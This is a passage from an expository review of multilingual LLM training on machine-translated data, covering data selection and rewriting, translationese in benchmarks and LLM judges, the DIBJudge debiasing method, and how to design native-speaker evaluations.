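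The researchers also compared sets of different sizes in eight languages. The average win rate was highest with 1,000 selected records, 10.1% lower with 10,000 selected records, and 6.2% lower with the full, unfiltered set of 52,000. They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it is odd that 10,000 selected records did worse than the full set. Training passed over each set three times, so the model received about 52 times as many updates with the full set as with the smallest, which therefore changed it least. A random sample of 1,000 records would have shown how much of the gain came from the selection.

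Training on the selected data did not guarantee good writing. The paper illustrates the model's better grasp of local culture with part of its French answer about a trip to Corsica. The excerpt mentions a local sausage, but it also has *mon visit* for *ma visite* ("my visit") and *corsique* for *corse* ("Corsican").

#### Keeping languages apart

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LangGPS*, select records by how clearly a model separates their language from others. They feed each record to the model and take the vector it produces at the last token. Each record then gets a silhouette score:

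$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here, a is the record's average distance from other records in its own language, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other language. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the record is closer, on average, to records in another language than to those in its own.

The test used 97,696 records in 31 languages from the mostly human-written Aya Dataset. Existing selection methods, which look at features such as quality and variety, gave inconsistent gains. These methods worked better when applied only to records with high silhouette scores, especially for comprehension tasks and low-resource languages. But records with very high scores can be too similar to each other, and those with low scores seem to help the model connect languages.

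A low score might also help identify translated records that still contain a lot of English, but Ye and colleagues did not test translated data. The method seems unlikely to remove translationese, because stiff and idiomatic records could both be clearly Swahili.

#### Filtering before translation

Some faults are easier to remove from the English data before it is translated. Zhao and colleagues cite a study that used ChatGPT to rate the 52,000 English Alpaca records and kept about 9,000. A model trained on those records followed instructions better than one trained on all of them. Judges are usually most reliable in English, and a developer who removes false or useless answers first does not have to pay to translate them. The same pass could remove spelling exercises and rhymes, which rarely work after translation. Later filters would then only have to catch the errors that translation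 introduces.

### Rewriting instead of discarding

Rewriting keeps every record and is the only one of these methods that can remove translationese from a dataset where nearly all records have it. In *Lost in Literalism*, for example, GPT-4 made its translations more natural by polishing them.

Liu and colleagues trained MIDB, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite translated records the way experts had. About 23% of the experts' revisions improved the content, 24% corrected the translation, and the rest were local adaptations. The researchers used only the 30% of examples that the experts had changed most, because adding lightly edited ones tended to make the model worse.

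An LLM judge preferred the rewritten records in every language tested. In Portuguese, for example, it preferred the rewritten version in 46% of cases and the original in 9%. Human experts also preferred the answers of the model trained on rewritten records. The share they preferred exceeded the share they rejected by between 28 percentage points in Greek and 88 in Portuguese, both in the second round of a conversation test.

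MIDB's prompt also includes instructions to make the text more specific and detailed and to add logical steps, so fixing translations probably accounts for only part of the gain. A fair test would compare MIDB with rewriting the English records in the same way before translating them. Neither MIDB nor M-DaQ compared rewriting with selection, so it is not known which makes better use of the same translated data.

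Rewriting can also change a dataset's diversity. When Mora and colleagues rewrote translated prompts to sound more natural, the vocabulary became more diverse, but making the prompts harder reduced diversity. A rewriting model can add errors too, so its output still needs checking.

Models probably still write Livonian too badly to correct the 1,000 Livonian records that Purason and colleagues made, but there are few enough for people to correct. At the Kazakh annotators' pace of about 177 records a day, one fluent speaker could correct them all in about six working days, or perhaps a few weeks if the translations need much more work.

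## Can benchmarks and automatic judges detect the damage?

Developers who train a model on translated data often test it on an English benchmark translated into the same language and have an LLM judge score the open-ended answers. This test can miss the faults that translation causes, because the translated questions have much the same foreign subjects and phrasing as the training data. If the judge also scores translated text too highly, the model can do well even though native speakers find its writing poor.

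CroCo's evaluation has some of this circularity. Zhang and colleagues trained on machine-translated prompts and tested the resulting models on a multilingual extension of ArenaHard, an English benchmark. To justify their choice of LLM judges, they tested the judges on M-RewardBench, which is also machine-translated from English. A Qwen model scored 90.8% and Mistral's Magistral 78.9%. Qwen's judgments indicated that CroCo had brought its models closer to larger Gemma models in most languages, while Magistral's indicated this only in English. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt Magistral's ability to judge other languages. They may be right, but their main evidence for trusting Qwen more is its score on a translated benchmark.

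### What translated questions measure

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether a translated benchmark can stand in for a native one. They ran 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on seven native test sets in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian, which all have a fair amount of text. They compared the resulting rankings with a version of Kendall's τ, which without ties is

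$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

C is the number of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. The value was as high as 0.89 for tests resembling school exams, which means that about 19 in 20 pairs were ranked in the same order. For SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51, or about three in four pairs.

Some of this agreement arises because large models beat small ones on almost any test. The researchers therefore checked whether the translated score still helped predict the native one after accounting for model size and general command of the language. It clearly did for four of the seven sets and marginally for two, but not for SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts is also the only set with open-ended answers, so its local content or its format could be the reason.

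Good agreement on exams doesn't show how well a model writes. A model that picks one of four options never has to choose between *något fånigt hände* and *en fånig sak hände*, even when the questions are native rather than translated. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared benchmark rankings with votes on LMArena, a website where users rate models' answers. The two disagreed most about versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning versions did far better on both translated mathematics and INCLUDE, a set of native exam questions. The paper suggests that such benchmarks largely track reasoning and knowledge in English.

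Translation quality also affects benchmark scores. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that scores on a human-translated version of MMLU matched users' votes better than scores on a machine-translated one. A poor translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes this problem in Winogrande, where a model must choose which of two things fills a gap. An invented French example is *La coupe n'entre pas dans le sac parce que ___ est trop grande* ("The cup doesn't fit in the bag because ___ is too big"). The feminine ending of *grande* matches *coupe* but not *sac*, so a model can answer from grammar without understanding the situation.

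Similar scores on a translated benchmark are weak evidence that two models' training data were equally good. Chen and colleagues, for example, found gaps between models on native tests that did not appear consistently on translated MMLU.

### M-RewardBench

M-RewardBench, the translated preference test by Gureja and colleagues, scores a reward model or LLM judge by how often it picks the response that was labeled better in English. Across 23 languages, LLM judges scored on average 3% lower than in English, while other kinds of reward model scored over 8% lower. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on safety and 2 on reasoning.

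Some of this drop may come from the test rather than the models, because scores were lower with NLLB's weaker translations than with Google's. If every system translates a language badly, a developer could not easily tell whether a low score came from a weak judge or a mistranslated test.

A high score, however, does not show that a judge detects unnatural wording. The same system translated both responses in a pair, so they probably contain similar traces of English, and a judge could choose correctly from content alone. Gureja and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences. They class all 23 languages as medium- or high-resource.

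One part of M-RewardBench tests judgements of wording, using pairs of human-rated translations between English and either German or Chinese. When one German translation was the best of five and the other the worst, GPT-4o picked the better one 95% of the time. When the two had similar ratings, it was right only 61% of the time and no model did better than 69%, where guessing would score 50%. The difference between idiomatic text and good translationese may often be as small as the difference between these similarly rated translations.

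### Do judges prefer translated text?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, investigated this directly. (They are not the team behind CroCo.) Their main test worked as follows:

1. They took texts from Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. They chose ten languages from each of three tiers: high-resource (such as Finnish), medium-resource (such as Kazakh) and low-resource (such as Guarani and Tibetan). Each language had 200 items.
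2. For each item, they used NLLB to make a back-translated version of the human text, with a length within 5% of the original.
3. They asked an LLM judge which version was the better response to a request to write a reading test.
4. They asked again with the two versions in reverse order, because judges often favour a particular position.

The bias score counts only the items on which the judge made the same choice both times:

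$$S_{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{\text{items where the judge chose the machine version both times}}{\text{items where the judge made the same choice both times}}$$

Suppose a judge is consistent on 160 of the 200 items and chooses the machine version on 20 of those 160. Its score is 20/160, or 0.125. A judge that always prefers the human text scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. Only a score above 0.5 means the judge chooses the machine version more often than the human one.

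GPT-4o showed minimal bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The researchers also planted errors in the machine versions, for example by marking a wrong answer as correct, so a good judge should always reject them. They ran this test on Belebele, Aya Dataset answers and XL-Sum summaries. The table gives average bias scores for the Qwen3 model they used to build their own judge.

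| Languages | Belebele | Aya | XL-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.071 |
| Medium-resource | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| Low-resource | 0.126 | 0.272 | 0.172 |

The judge made the most mistakes in low-resource languages on all three datasets, but it still usually preferred the human version. Every average was well below 0.5, and the highest score for a single language was 0.47, for Yoruba in Aya. These figures do not support the paper's claim that judges systematically favour machine-translated text.

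Poor comprehension alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a judge spots the planted error in a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, independently each time. It will make the same choice twice on k + (1 − k)/2 of the items and choose the machine version twice on (1 − k)/4, so

$$S_{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{1-k}{2(1+k)}$$

A judge with no preference for translationese would score 0.125 if it spotted 60% of the errors, almost exactly the low-resource result for Belebele. If it spotted 30%, it would score 0.27, the low-resource result for Aya.

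The paper's examples add to this doubt. In the Chinese examples from Aya and XL-Sum, the version with the planted error is the human text with a few words changed, not a back-translation, so it has no added translationese for the judge to prefer. If the other items are like this, these two columns mainly measure how well the judge detects errors.

#### The human texts are translations too

Belebele has a further problem, because most of its "human-authored" texts are themselves translations from English. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) took the passages from a collection of human translations of English articles from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage. They had the questions written in English and then translated by people, who were told to keep ambiguous wording in line with the passages. They acknowledge that this could increase translationese.

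In every language except English, the judge therefore compared a human translation with a machine's reworking of it. This can show whether a judge prefers a machine's wording to a translator's, but not how it judges text that a native speaker wrote from scratch. The bias against such text could be larger or smaller. Aya is a better source because speakers wrote most of its records. Thellmann and colleagues also used Belebele to measure general command of a language, so that measure depends on translated text as well.

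#### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges confuse quality with closeness to English and with predictability from English. They measure these as

$$\mathrm{LAS}(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_l(x),\mathbf{c}_{\mathrm{en},l}\big), \qquad \mathrm{CSS}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{P(x_i\mid e,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

A language model processes text in L layers. The vector **h**_l(x) represents text x at layer l, and **c**_en,l is the centre of the vectors for English text at that layer. LAS is high when the model represents x much as it represents English text. CSS is low when a model given the English translation e can easily predict the T tokens of x.

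The judge chose the machine version more often when its LAS was higher than the human version's and when its CSS was lower. However, an appendix reports the opposite relationship for LAS, so the evidence on LAS is inconsistent.

Both findings are also only correlations, and a judge that scored only quality could produce them. A garbled back-translation is hard to predict from the English, and a judge should reject it. The machine version would then win mainly when it was predictable. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary predictability while keeping quality the same.

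### Training a less biased judge

The same team's remedy, DIBJudge, tries to separate information about quality from the two suspected causes of bias. An encoder turns each input into two sets of vectors, Z_r and Z_b, and the judge bases its verdict on Z_r. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{compress}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bias}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{disc}}$$

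The first term trains the judge to give correct verdicts, and the second limits how much information Z_r can carry. The third makes Z_b capture closeness to English and predictability. The last penalises correlations between Z_r and Z_b, to keep what Z_b captures out of Z_r. The weights β, γ and λ set the balance between the terms.

The table compares DIBJudge's accuracy with that of the original Qwen3 model and of mR3, an earlier judge built from the same model and trained on the same data.

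| Judge (8 billion parameters) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 86.1% | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| mR3 | 88.6% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| DIBJudge | 91.4% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

The gain on MM-Eval is the most persuasive because that test relies more on data from native speakers. On its Swahili portion, DIBJudge scored 81.5% and mR3 scored 77.5%.

DIBJudge also lowered the bias scores. Each cell below gives the average after ordinary SFT, then for DIBJudge, again with planted errors.

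| Languages | Belebele | Aya | XL-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.074 → 0.012 | 0.103 → 0.043 | 0.086 → 0.022 |
| Medium-resource | 0.085 → 0.013 | 0.138 → 0.055 | 0.123 → 0.012 |
| Low-resource | 0.117 → 0.097 | 0.266 → 0.164 | 0.168 → 0.069 |

In these figures, the improvement is proportionally smallest in low-resource settings on all three datasets, and on Belebele it is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers, however, describe the improvement as strongest in those settings.

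DIBJudge may also be unsuitable for checking whether a model writes naturally. A simple classifier could tell human from machine-translated text with 82.4% accuracy using an ordinary fine-tuned judge's vectors, but only about 50% using DIBJudge's Z_r. A judge without this information is unlikely to reward translationese, but may also be unable to penalise it. This matters less when a judge is used for on-policy training, since judges that wrote poor Norwegian could still train a fluent Norwegian model.

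### The language of the instructions

Translationese can also distort comparisons of prompting methods. Earlier studies suggested that models do better with English instructions even when the task is in another language. Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese* that the non-English instructions in these studies were often translated from English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. When they removed this effect, they found the advantage of English was "not overwhelming".

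*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trained judges for Basque and Spanish, found that English evaluation instructions were sufficient and often preferable. However, it compared them with translated instructions, and criteria first written in Basque might do better. A developer whose only alternative is translated criteria can still reasonably keep the English original.

### What a sound evaluation needs

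Test questions should come from speakers of the language, who can ask about local life and phrase requests as they normally would. The answers should be open-ended, because multiple-choice tests cannot reveal unnatural writing. A useful test of a Norwegian model would include everyday requests, such as a note to a neighbour, as well as questions about Norway. Testing safety also requires harmful requests that speakers wrote themselves, along with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

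Raters should compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and should judge language and content separately, as voters did in the Basque experiment. With a single overall score, a detailed answer in stiff Norwegian could beat a shorter one in good Norwegian, and the developer would not learn that the model's language was stiff. Raters may miss traces of translation that show only in how often a model uses a construction, so the developer should also compare a large sample of the model's writing with native text.

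The number of ratings needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If speakers prefer one model with probability p, the number of independent comparisons needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, ignoring ties.

| True preference for the better model | Comparisons needed |
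|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |

Ratings of the same pair of answers are not independent, so adding prompts is usually better than collecting more votes per prompt. Using many raters also helps, because a few people may share a dialect or a taste for formal writing.

LLM judges can extend this work if native speakers have first checked them in the language concerned. The check should include pairs of answers with the same content, one native and one that reads like a translation. Such checks are often missing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings and found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much. Most of the papers used a single judge model, and the survey lists only one that combined the verdicts of several.

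Livonian has no native speakers left to do the rating. If all of the roughly 30 people who can communicate in it took part, they would each need to make about 26 of 780 comparisons. Their preferences might not match those of earlier native speakers, but they are nearly everyone who could use the model today.
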